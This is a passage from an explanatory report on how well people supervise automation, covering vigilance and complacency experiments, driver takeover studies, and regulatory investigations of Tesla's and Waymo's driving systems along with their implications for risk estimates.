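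This is a theory, and Siddique offers no experiment with safety engineers to support the size of the effects. But it fits the fault-tree experiments, where an incomplete diagram had a similar effect. A company could test it fairly cheaply by giving some engineers the draft at the start and others only after they had written their own analysis.

### Forecasts and actual accidents

People usually trust a safety forecast more if it comes from experts, combines several opinions or follows a formal procedure. In *Forecasts or Fortune-Telling* (2017), Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander ask whether these features improve the forecast as much as they increase people's confidence in it. The ASSURANCE teams had expertise and formal methods, yet even with shared assumptions their highest estimate for the truck's unloading arm was 14,000 times the lowest. At least one of the two must have been wrong by a factor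 of more than 100. Finding out which would take a record of accidents, and serious accidents are rare.

Nuclear power is one of the few fields in which a risk assessment can be compared with outcomes. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and five cores had melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one melt per 3,000 reactor-years, almost seven times the estimated rate.

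A single tsunami led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so counting three accidents is fairer than counting five melted cores. If the study's estimate were right, the expected number of accidents in that time would be 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. This suggests that the estimate was too optimistic for the world's reactors, but it is weak evidence about the reactors the study assessed, which were American water-cooled reactors and not the Chernobyl design.

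The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also shows that the false indicator at Halden was plausible. A relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open while a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The operators took more than two hours to close the valve behind it.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 *Challenger* accident, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate was close to this rate, and the managers' lowest estimate was too low by a factor of about 1,500. A general human tendency to underestimate hazards would not explain such a large difference between two groups in one organisation.

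People tend to compare risk estimates with outcomes after a disaster, which favours cases where the estimate was too low. A fairer test would follow every system that a regulator approved in a given period, including those that never had an accident. Suppose there were 1,000 systems, each estimated to have an accident once in 10,000 years. About one accident should happen among them in ten years. If there were ten accidents, the estimates would almost certainly be too low as a group, even though nobody could prove any single estimate wrong.

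## Experiments on people who supervise automation

When experimenters make automation fail on purpose, the share of supervisors who don't respond in time ranges from almost none to about two thirds. Much of this variation depends on what else the supervisors have to do and what they expect the automation to handle.

### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, British airmen who searched for submarines by radar seemed to miss more contacts as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to check this. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in one-second steps for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times each half hour. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, reported that they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half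 hour and just over a quarter in each later half hour.

Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's clock test did not involve automation, but people who supervise automation also go long stretches without needing to act. His signal was harder to catch than most failures because a double step lasted only a moment, while a car's drift out of its lane is visible for seconds.

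Supervisors also miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, even early in a watch. This is called the rare-target effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

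Some of these misses happened because participants pressed the wrong key. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that the effect could persist for some kinds of target even when participants could make corrections. It also appeared in a phone game in which players screened luggage and some targets were much rarer. Mitroff and Adam Biggs (2014) found that players spotted about 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only about 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

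A company can limit the vigilance decrement with breaks and shorter shifts, but these don't make failures less rare. If the rare-target effect carries over to supervision, even a well-rested supervisor will miss a larger share of failures as the automation improves.

### Automation complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation less well once it has seemed reliable. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred on a computer screen and pumped fuel between an aircraft's tanks. Meanwhile, an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected most of the malfunctions they showed.

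*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The automation always missed two of the sixteen for some participants and seven for others. For a third group, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants had ten seconds to catch each malfunction the automation missed.

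People whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures on average, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. The gap was clear within about 20 minutes. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the final session, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

The share of failures that people caught did not differ significantly between constant automation that missed two malfunctions per ten minutes and constant automation that missed seven, but the subgroups were so small that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. If people missed two-thirds of the failures in both cases, about 1.3 malfunctions per ten minutes went uncorrected with the better automation and 4.7 with the worse, so the better automation still produced a better overall result. But both systems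 failed so often that the comparison is weak evidence about automation that fails once in several months.

When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures, and the automation's reliability no longer affected how many they caught. This is encouraging for supervisors who have no other task, at least when failures come every few minutes. It also makes Uber's decision to give the test driver the second task of entering notes on a tablet look worse.

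The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling such behaviour complacency. The researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, and a person with three tasks may reasonably look least at the one that the automation usually handles. Moray argued that to prove complacency, experimenters would have to show that people looked at the gauges less often than an ideal observer would. His objection is a good reason not to blame the supervisor, but a risk analyst has to use the same miss probability whether the supervisor was careless or had too much to watch.

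In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### When automation takes over more of the task

Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared systems doing more of this work with systems doing less. Because the experiments measured different things, they ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

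| Outcome | Average correlation with the amount of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −0.34 |
| Workload as reported by the operator | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation improved people's performance while it worked but worsened it when the automation failed. The decline seemed steepest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. That boundary may well be real, but the evidence for it is thin. Six studies had compared systems on either side of it, and the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. But according to the meta-analysis's individual results, only two of the six had measured performance after a failure, and two of its four authors had worked on both of those studies.

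A correlation between rankings also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A system that raised the miss probability from 1% to 2% could get the same score as one that raised it from 1% to 50%. So the meta-analysis supports Bainbridge's argument about the direction of the change, but an analyst cannot get a miss probability from it.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. In a 2020 paper on experiments with nuclear control rooms, they reported no sign of the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that these experiments had not tested it properly. Three of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used professionals. Onnasch and colleagues saw no difference between them and the novices, but three studies are too few to establish whether the two groups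 differ.

### How long drivers need to take over

Much of the research on automated driving concerns Level 3 cars, which ask the driver to take over. Takeover time is usually measured from that request to the driver's first action. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time in a study was typically around three seconds.

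In their review, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

For a risk assessment, the slowest takeover times matter more than the average. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, which a review of averages cannot show. But the review found that the spread of takeover times grows with their average, so a modest increase in the average can mean a large increase for the slowest drivers.

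Suppose that takeover times average three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 2% of drivers would need more than seven seconds. If a visual task raised the average to four seconds and the standard deviation to two, almost 8% would. The average would rise by a third, but the probability of missing a seven-second deadline would nearly quadruple.

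Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, notes that drivers who have more time to take over from the automation generally take longer and also perform better. Many evidently use the extra time to look around before they act. Drivers given ten seconds in an experiment may therefore appear slower than they could be, and some of the quick takeovers by drivers given three seconds may be hasty swerves.

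These takeover times also apply only when the car detects that it needs help and alerts the driver. In the Ford and Tesla crashes, nothing prompted the driver to take over, and the figures don't include the time a driver needs to notice a failure without a prompt.

### Watching the road from an automated car

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether the vigilance decrement occurs in automated driving. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the automation could not detect. The share of hazards they noticed fell steeply during the drive, and their reactions slowed. They described the task as demanding and stressful.

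In 2019 the same researchers reported a second experiment, with 60 students, on why attention declined. The simulated car drove itself at 60 mph through fog past cars waiting at intersections. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 15 inches into the student's lane, and the student had to press a button when they saw a car sticking out. Each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second.

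Some students passed a waiting car every two seconds and others every four. The cars alternated between left and right for some students and appeared on a random side for others. Students missed more hazards when cars came more often and when the side was random. Overload explains the result better than boredom, which should have been worse in the easier conditions. Overload may not explain what happens on an empty motorway, where a driver has far less to inspect.

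Detection declined mainly between the first and second ten minutes, sooner than the half hour Bainbridge had cited. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports a decline of as much as 21% after 40 minutes. But false alarms also became rarer, so the decline may come partly from students becoming more reluctant to press the button, as well as from seeing less.

The experiment described in Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) is better evidence that performance declines with time than of how often drivers would miss an actual hazard. The students had to judge a 15-inch difference in a third of a second, which is much harder than noticing a truck across the road. Greenlee says that drivers have to stay alert, but goes too far in adding that the research "clearly shows that is not happening".

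Obvious hazards also seem to attract attention quickly. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), participants looked away from the road for different lengths of time before they saw a road scene. The time spent looking away affected neither how many imminent hazards they detected nor how quickly they detected them. This shows that a driver can spot an obvious danger soon after looking up. However, a driver may still look up too late, and the participants knew that they were supposed to find hazards.

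In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings from research on how much partial automation changes where drivers look. Some studies report many more glances away from the road while the automation is on, but others do not.

Even drivers who look at a hazard in time may respond late. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers encountered pedestrians and other hazards with and without a system that let them take their hands off the wheel. The automation apparently made little difference to when they first looked at a hazard, apart from one result that the researchers suspect was due to chance. But with the automation on, drivers began to brake or steer later, when they were closer to a collision. Most drivers anticipated the hazard when driving by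 hand.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 106 drivers in a real car on a Swedish test track. For half an hour, the car followed another almost faultlessly at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). Then the car in front swerved around a filled garbage bag or a car-shaped balloon, and the participant had about three seconds to respond. The obstacle had also been briefly visible across a bend 14 seconds before the car would reach it.

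| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short, general instructions | None | 6 steered away, the car braked for everyone |
| 2 | 16 | Manual stressing the driver's responsibility | To watch the road | 5 hit the obstacle |
| 3, first half | 30 | Class on what the system could not detect | To watch the road | 7 hit the obstacle |
| 3, second half | 30 | The same class | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 hit the obstacle |

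In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once. One was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. Only one driver began to steer before the car braked automatically, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others would have acted in time if it had not braked.

In the other two experiments, the car did not respond to the obstacle, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit it. The reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road for most of the drive, and drivers in the third experiment had learned that the system did not detect objects in the road. Telling drivers to hold the wheel did not help, and seven of the nine who crashed in that group had their hands on it.

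In interviews, 11 of the 16 people who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Others said they had thought the car was in control. The people who crashed in the last two experiments rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the rest. Participants gave these ratings afterwards, so those who had crashed may have overstated how much they had trusted the car.

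The finding matters most for systems that check only where the driver is looking. Ford's monitor in San Antonio classified a driver as attentive although he was mostly looking at a screen. Stricter rules about glances could correct that error, but even a perfect gaze monitor would have missed most of the problem in Victor's experiments.

The five drivers who crashed in the second experiment all kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. The paper's percentages for the third experiment imply that six of the 16 people who crashed had glanced away in those seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. Glancing away was clearly dangerous, since six of the nine people who did it crashed, but ten of the 51 who kept looking ahead also crashed. If a monitor had prevented all six crashes that followed a late glance away, 15 of the 76 drivers, or 20%, would still have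 hit the obstacle.

With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the miss probability runs from about 19% to 39%. Even its lower end is well above the 10% threshold for "difficult or impossible to control" in ISO 26262. An analyst could not reasonably have rated this event "simply controllable" on the grounds that the drivers were attentive and trained.

The same figure would be wrong for many other failures. The researchers chose an obstacle that another car hid until the last few seconds, much like the stopped Honda in San Antonio. No group drove the course by hand for comparison, and some drivers might have hit the bag in an ordinary car too. All the participants worked for Volvo, knew that they were in an experiment and had a safety driver on board. Some who crashed said that hitting the object had probably not been dangerous in a controlled test, and two in the second experiment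 had deliberately left the car to deal with the object. They might have acted differently if they had thought they were in real danger.

### Four ways to miss a failure

When automation fails, its supervisor can go wrong at several points before making a response that prevents harm. The experiments distinguish four of these points, though a single miss can involve more than one.

| What goes wrong | Example from an experiment | What a gaze monitor would detect |
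|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Volvo drivers without reminders looked away for over eight seconds | The problem itself |
| Looking without noticing | Radiologists missed a gorilla in a lung scan | Nothing |
| Noticing but expecting the system to act | Volvo drivers watched the obstacle and waited | Nothing |
| Acting too late | Hands-off drivers braked or steered later than manual drivers | Nothing, if the driver was looking |

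Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) tested for it by asking 24 radiologists to look for small nodules in lung scans, one of which contained an inserted picture of a gorilla. Twenty did not report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that most of those had looked straight at it. The radiologists' expertise at the task apparently included ignoring everything that didn't look like a nodule. A test driver who has learned which mistakes the software usually makes could similarly overlook a new one.

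It is hard to tell whether a driver who looked at a hazard failed to notice it or noticed it and waited. Four of the five people who hit the bag in Victor's second experiment had looked at it earlier but said they had not perceived it before the car ahead swerved. Victor and colleagues favour the explanation that drivers saw the obstacle and wrongly predicted what their own car would do, but they acknowledge that inattentional blindness is possible. The drivers' later accounts cannot settle this, because a driver may not know exactly when they noticed something.

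The choice of safeguard depends on why the driver fails to act. A camera can detect a driver who is looking at a phone, and a loud warning may help one who has overlooked an obstacle, if the car has detected it. Neither corrects a driver's belief that the car will brake. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge.

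Acting too late can also be a sensible response to an unclear situation. Taking over whenever the car approaches an obstacle would make the automation pointless, so drivers learn to give it time. Suppose the car normally starts braking three seconds before it would reach an obstacle. If the driver needs two seconds to notice that it has not braked and to respond, only one second remains. A person driving by hand does not have to wait to see whether the car will brake, so an assessor who uses a reaction time from research on ordinary driving will leave out this wait.

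### Remote operators and several vehicles

Remote supervision adds another way to miss a failure, since the operator may be busy with a different vehicle. Researchers studied this problem in military drones and robots before driverless taxis existed. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel monitor and redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that flew themselves. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16. The results suggested that performance starts to suffer when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time.

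Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple measure of an operator's capacity in 2003, which they called fan-out. In a common version,

number of vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. If each vehicle runs for 58 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one operator could look after 30 vehicles (58/2 + 1).

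That may be a reasonable staffing estimate if the vehicles can wait for help, but it would be dangerous otherwise. An operator with 30 such vehicles would have no spare time. Even with ten, the other nine would occupy the operator for about 18 minutes of every hour, so roughly 30% of calls for help would come while the operator was busy. If a problem needed a response within seconds, the operator would have at least a 30% chance of missing it, even if always attentive. With two vehicles, that chance would be about 3%.

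The calculation assumes that each vehicle's need for help is independent of the others'. A sudden storm or a power cut that disables traffic lights could make many vehicles need help at once, and the operator would then be least available when demand was highest. The average workload on ordinary days would not reflect this.

The missile experiment measured how well operators handled many vehicles that needed decisions. It does not show how often a person watching a wall of screens would notice one car that made a mistake without raising an alarm. Vigilance research suggests that such mistakes would be hard to spot because they would be rare, could appear on any screen and might last only a few seconds. The students in Greenlee's second experiment missed more hazards when they had to check two sides of one road and could not predict which side would matter.

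### What an experiment can say about working supervisors

Most experiments make failures far more frequent than they are in real use. Greenlee's students met a hazard every 38 to 75 seconds on average, and Parasuraman's participants had to correct two to seven failures every ten minutes. In Victor's experiments, half an hour passed before the obstacle appeared. A car owner may go for months without having to prevent a crash. Both the rare-target effect and the research on complacency suggest that such an owner would miss more failures than a participant who has used the system for an hour. Participants probably also pay more attention than usual because they know they are being observed.

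Other features of experiments make supervisors look worse than they are. A student in a simulator cannot get hurt and may have little reason to try hard. The image has less detail than a real road, the seat may not move, and participants are often using the system for the first time. Researchers also tend to stage difficult failures, because they cannot learn what makes people fail if everyone responds correctly. No one can say in general whether these effects outweigh those that make supervisors look better than they are.

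Evidence on professional test drivers is especially scarce. Victor and colleagues excluded them, and the other driving experiments described here used ordinary drivers or students. Test drivers may do better while the software is immature, because Parasuraman's participants stayed alert when the automation's reliability varied, and people take over faster once they have done it before. That advantage should shrink as the software improves. Test drivers also work shifts of several hours, much longer than any drive in these experiments.

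A company that stages failures on a closed course to test its own supervisors will get about one realistic test from each person, because someone who has just hit a garbage bag will be looking for the next one. Supporting a miss probability of 1% would take 300 demands without a miss, and therefore about 300 drivers. Victor's 76 drivers were enough to rule out a miss probability that low for one kind of failure, but the company would have to repeat the test for every other kind.

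## Supervisors at work: data from vehicles and aircraft in service

Participants in an experiment usually supervise an unfamiliar system for an hour or less, while a car owner may supervise the same one every day for years. Researchers can study how drivers' attention changes over that longer period by putting cameras in cars on ordinary roads, though they rarely record a failure that would have caused a crash.

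### Attention over weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Ten drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and ten drove a Range Rover that had only adaptive cruise control. Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of disengagement in video of the drivers, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show such signs with Pilot Assist on as they had been at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with it on as when they drove without it.

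Ten drivers are a small sample, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road. But the change is in the direction expected from the complacency experiments, and it happened over weeks of ordinary driving.

A later IIHS study followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot for about 12,000 miles of automated driving. The car gave them 3,858 reminders to pay attention, roughly half of them while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and as they gained experience, far fewer reminders escalated into stronger warnings. This shows that they had learned to satisfy the system, which at that time checked for small movements of the steering wheel that a driver can make without looking up.

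Alberto Morando and colleagues (2021) at MIT studied where Tesla drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off, on 290 occasions. Before taking over, the drivers looked at the road less and took longer glances at things unrelated to driving than they did afterwards.

Another MIT group came to a more favourable conclusion. Lex Fridman and colleagues (2019) examined nearly 19,000 occasions when owners ended automated driving, many of them in tricky situations. The owners used Autopilot for about 35% of their miles, yet the researchers judged them still quite capable of noticing trouble and responding to it.

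The two MIT results are compatible, because a driver can look away more often and still look up in time. Fridman and colleagues suggest that one reason their drivers did well is that early versions of Autopilot needed help so often that owners learned its limits. But the study started from moments when the driver took over, so its data would leave out any error that the driver never noticed and that happened to do no harm. Therefore, neither this study nor a study of crashes can show how likely a driver is to miss an error.

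### What owners think their cars can do

In the Volvo test-track experiments, some drivers were looking at an obstacle and still hit it because they expected the car to deal with it. Surveys suggest that many owners have similar expectations. In a survey published in 2022, the IIHS asked roughly 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems whether they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

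| System | Users comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | 12% |

None of these systems can drive a car without supervision. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads, which may explain why its users were the most comfortable, but buyers of different brands may also differ in other ways. Drivers who feel comfortable may not act on it, so an analyst can't convert these percentages into miss probabilities. The percentages do make it unreasonable to assume that nearly all owners understand their role.

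A product's name alone may mislead people. In an earlier IIHS survey of about 2,000 drivers, Eric Teoh gave participants the names of five Level 2 systems without saying which companies made them. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with a third or less for each of the other names.

Manufacturers can encourage such beliefs more directly. Digital Trends (2026) reports that in December 2025, somebody asked Elon Musk whether drivers could text while using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla's official position is the opposite, and nearly every American state bans texting while driving.

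### Crashes that drivers had time to prevent

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 to 2024. NHTSA analysed 956 crashes it had learned of by the end of August 2023. It excluded 489 because there was too little information, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. In the others, the car left the road, either because the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering or because the surface was slippery.

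The 211 frontal collisions killed 14 people and injured 49. For 109 crashes, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long an engaged driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them (54%), including 19 in which it would have been visible for more than ten. Takeover times in experiments average around three seconds, so most drivers who were watching should have been able to respond to a hazard visible for five.

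The investigation had begun with crashes into emergency vehicles parked on highways, usually behind flashing lights, flares or cones. When NHTSA expanded the investigation in 2022, it had data on 16 such crashes. In those with video, drivers could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with enough data, none of the drivers braked or steered between five and two seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact, far too late for a driver to take over.

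These drivers missed hazards that an attentive driver would have caught. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design was not sufficient to keep drivers engaged, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add controls, without agreeing with that analysis. But the figures don't show how often drivers using Autopilot miss a hazard, because nobody recorded the errors that drivers corrected. The 211 crashes could be what remained of about 21,000 errors of this type if drivers caught 99% of them, or of about 1,050 if they caught 80%.

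It would also help to know how often people driving by hand hit something that they could have seen for five seconds, as distracted motorists do. Insurance records offer a rough comparison. In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation and found little evidence that it prevented crashes. They also did not report the large increase in crashes that one might expect if drivers had largely stopped watching. However, such records usually show only whether a car had the system, not whether it was on, so a moderate effect in either direction could easily go undetected.

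### The Full Self-Driving inquiries

NHTSA's current inquiry into FSD (EA26002) concerns failures that make it harder for a driver to supervise. FSD relies only on cameras, and sun glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. Tesla therefore gave its cars a system that is supposed to detect this and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view was impaired or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

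Low sun can blind the driver as well as the camera, so the driver is likely to be worse than usual at catching errors when FSD makes more of them. A late alert makes this worse, because until it comes the driver has no reason to suspect that the camera's view is poorer than their own.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. That would be an ordinary way for a company to underestimate a hazard, since it requires only inadequate data and no bias in judgement.

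NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and can lead to a recall. Investigators were to examine six more incidents and whether the updated warning system works. A Digital Trends timeline from October 2026 lists no later step, and NHTSA has not announced a finding that the cars are defective.

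A separate NHTSA inquiry, which began in October 2025, concerns FSD running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA had 58 reports at the start. Only three of the 44 complaints made to the agency involved a crash, compared with 11 of the 14 incidents it knew of from the press or from reports that companies must file. Drivers who stopped their car from running a red light, or who avoided a crash by luck, therefore appear in the record mainly if they complained.

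### Crashes in which nobody knows what the car was doing

Shortly before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through flares and cones on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car with two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and FSD was on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that both officers had serious injuries but left the hospital the next day, and that the driver was not drunk.

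When these reports appeared, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was engaged, and the California Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version. If the driver's account is right, the system missed a marked road closure, and the driver-monitoring camera either failed to detect that the driver was asleep or could not make the car stop in time. If the account is wrong, the crash has nothing to do with supervision. Later reporting on FSD has not settled whether the account is right.

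An earlier case is a good reason to wait for investigators' findings. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman, and local authorities first said that its driver assistance had been engaged. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary investigation found that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (FSD) by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He said he had turned FSD on and then passed out.

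Even when a company confirms that its system was engaged, the public may learn little else. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025 and were hit by other vehicles, killing both Tesla drivers. Tesla's reports to the regulator listed driver assistance as engaged, but Tesla blacked out the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information. Without the description, an outside analyst can't tell whether the car stopped because of a software error, because the driver did not respond to warnings, or for some other reason. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same objection about filings that came to light in November 2026.

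FSD's supervisors may now need to intervene less often. In November 2026 Tesla began to give some customers version 15, which it says improved the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. According to the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), driver monitoring also works better with hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the profiles for faster driving. If the factor of 25 is right, and drivers had been missing one dangerous error in 100, they would have to start missing one in four before the improvement disappeared. But the factor is Tesla's own figure for software it had only just released, and owners will take months to get used to it.

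### Remote staff

In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how often their automated cars needed help from remote staff. None would tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Nobody outside the companies can calculate how reliable the remote staff are without knowing how often they are asked to help.

The companies did answer some other questions. Tesla's remote staff, unlike most, can drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph. Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need only a local driving licence. The average one-way delay in sending information ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

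When staff only give advice, these delays do not seem to be the serious danger that the senator's office describes. A car at 30 mph travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, but a person usually needs several times as long to look at an unfamiliar scene and answer a question about it, and the car is often stopped while it waits. Delay matters much more when a person drives the car remotely, and Tesla gave no figures for that delay.

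Every company also told the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, that casts doubt on this. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Drivers in both directions must stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

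The automation had already responded correctly, but the person's answer reversed that response. An assessment that counts remote staff only as a safeguard omits this kind of error. It would need separate estimates of the chance that an agent misreads the scene and the chance that the car accepts the agent's answer.

The senator's report raises the possibility that the agent lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture. A missing licence is unlikely to be the explanation, since the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's exception to the licence rule applies to its staff abroad. The NTSB has not said why the agent answered wrongly. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped, so the mistake was not unique to remote agents.

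The remote agent's error does not explain the whole series of incidents. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded another six. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 to correct the software and said that all of them had received the remedy by November. Most of the violations happened after that, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a review of whether the remedy had been adequate. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

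The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency also looked into another Waymo car that passed a bus in Austin on March 25. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In another incident that January, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The remote agent involved could not have braked for the child. The agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

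### Trained drivers in test fleets

Professional test drivers have more reason to stay alert than car owners do, and more practice. In a 2023 study, Mengdi Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 of them. The drivers described how they coped with faulty software and adjusted their expectations of the car as they got to know it. The researchers concluded that the drivers had to bear risks that had built up in earlier stages of development. This fits what happened at Uber, where engineers relied on the person at the wheel to avoid hitting jaywalkers.

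The interviews reveal skills that a risk assessment can easily miss. A driver who has learned where the software tends to fail can prepare before the car gets there, and may take over so early that no one would call it an emergency. But people who describe their own work can't report hazards they never noticed.

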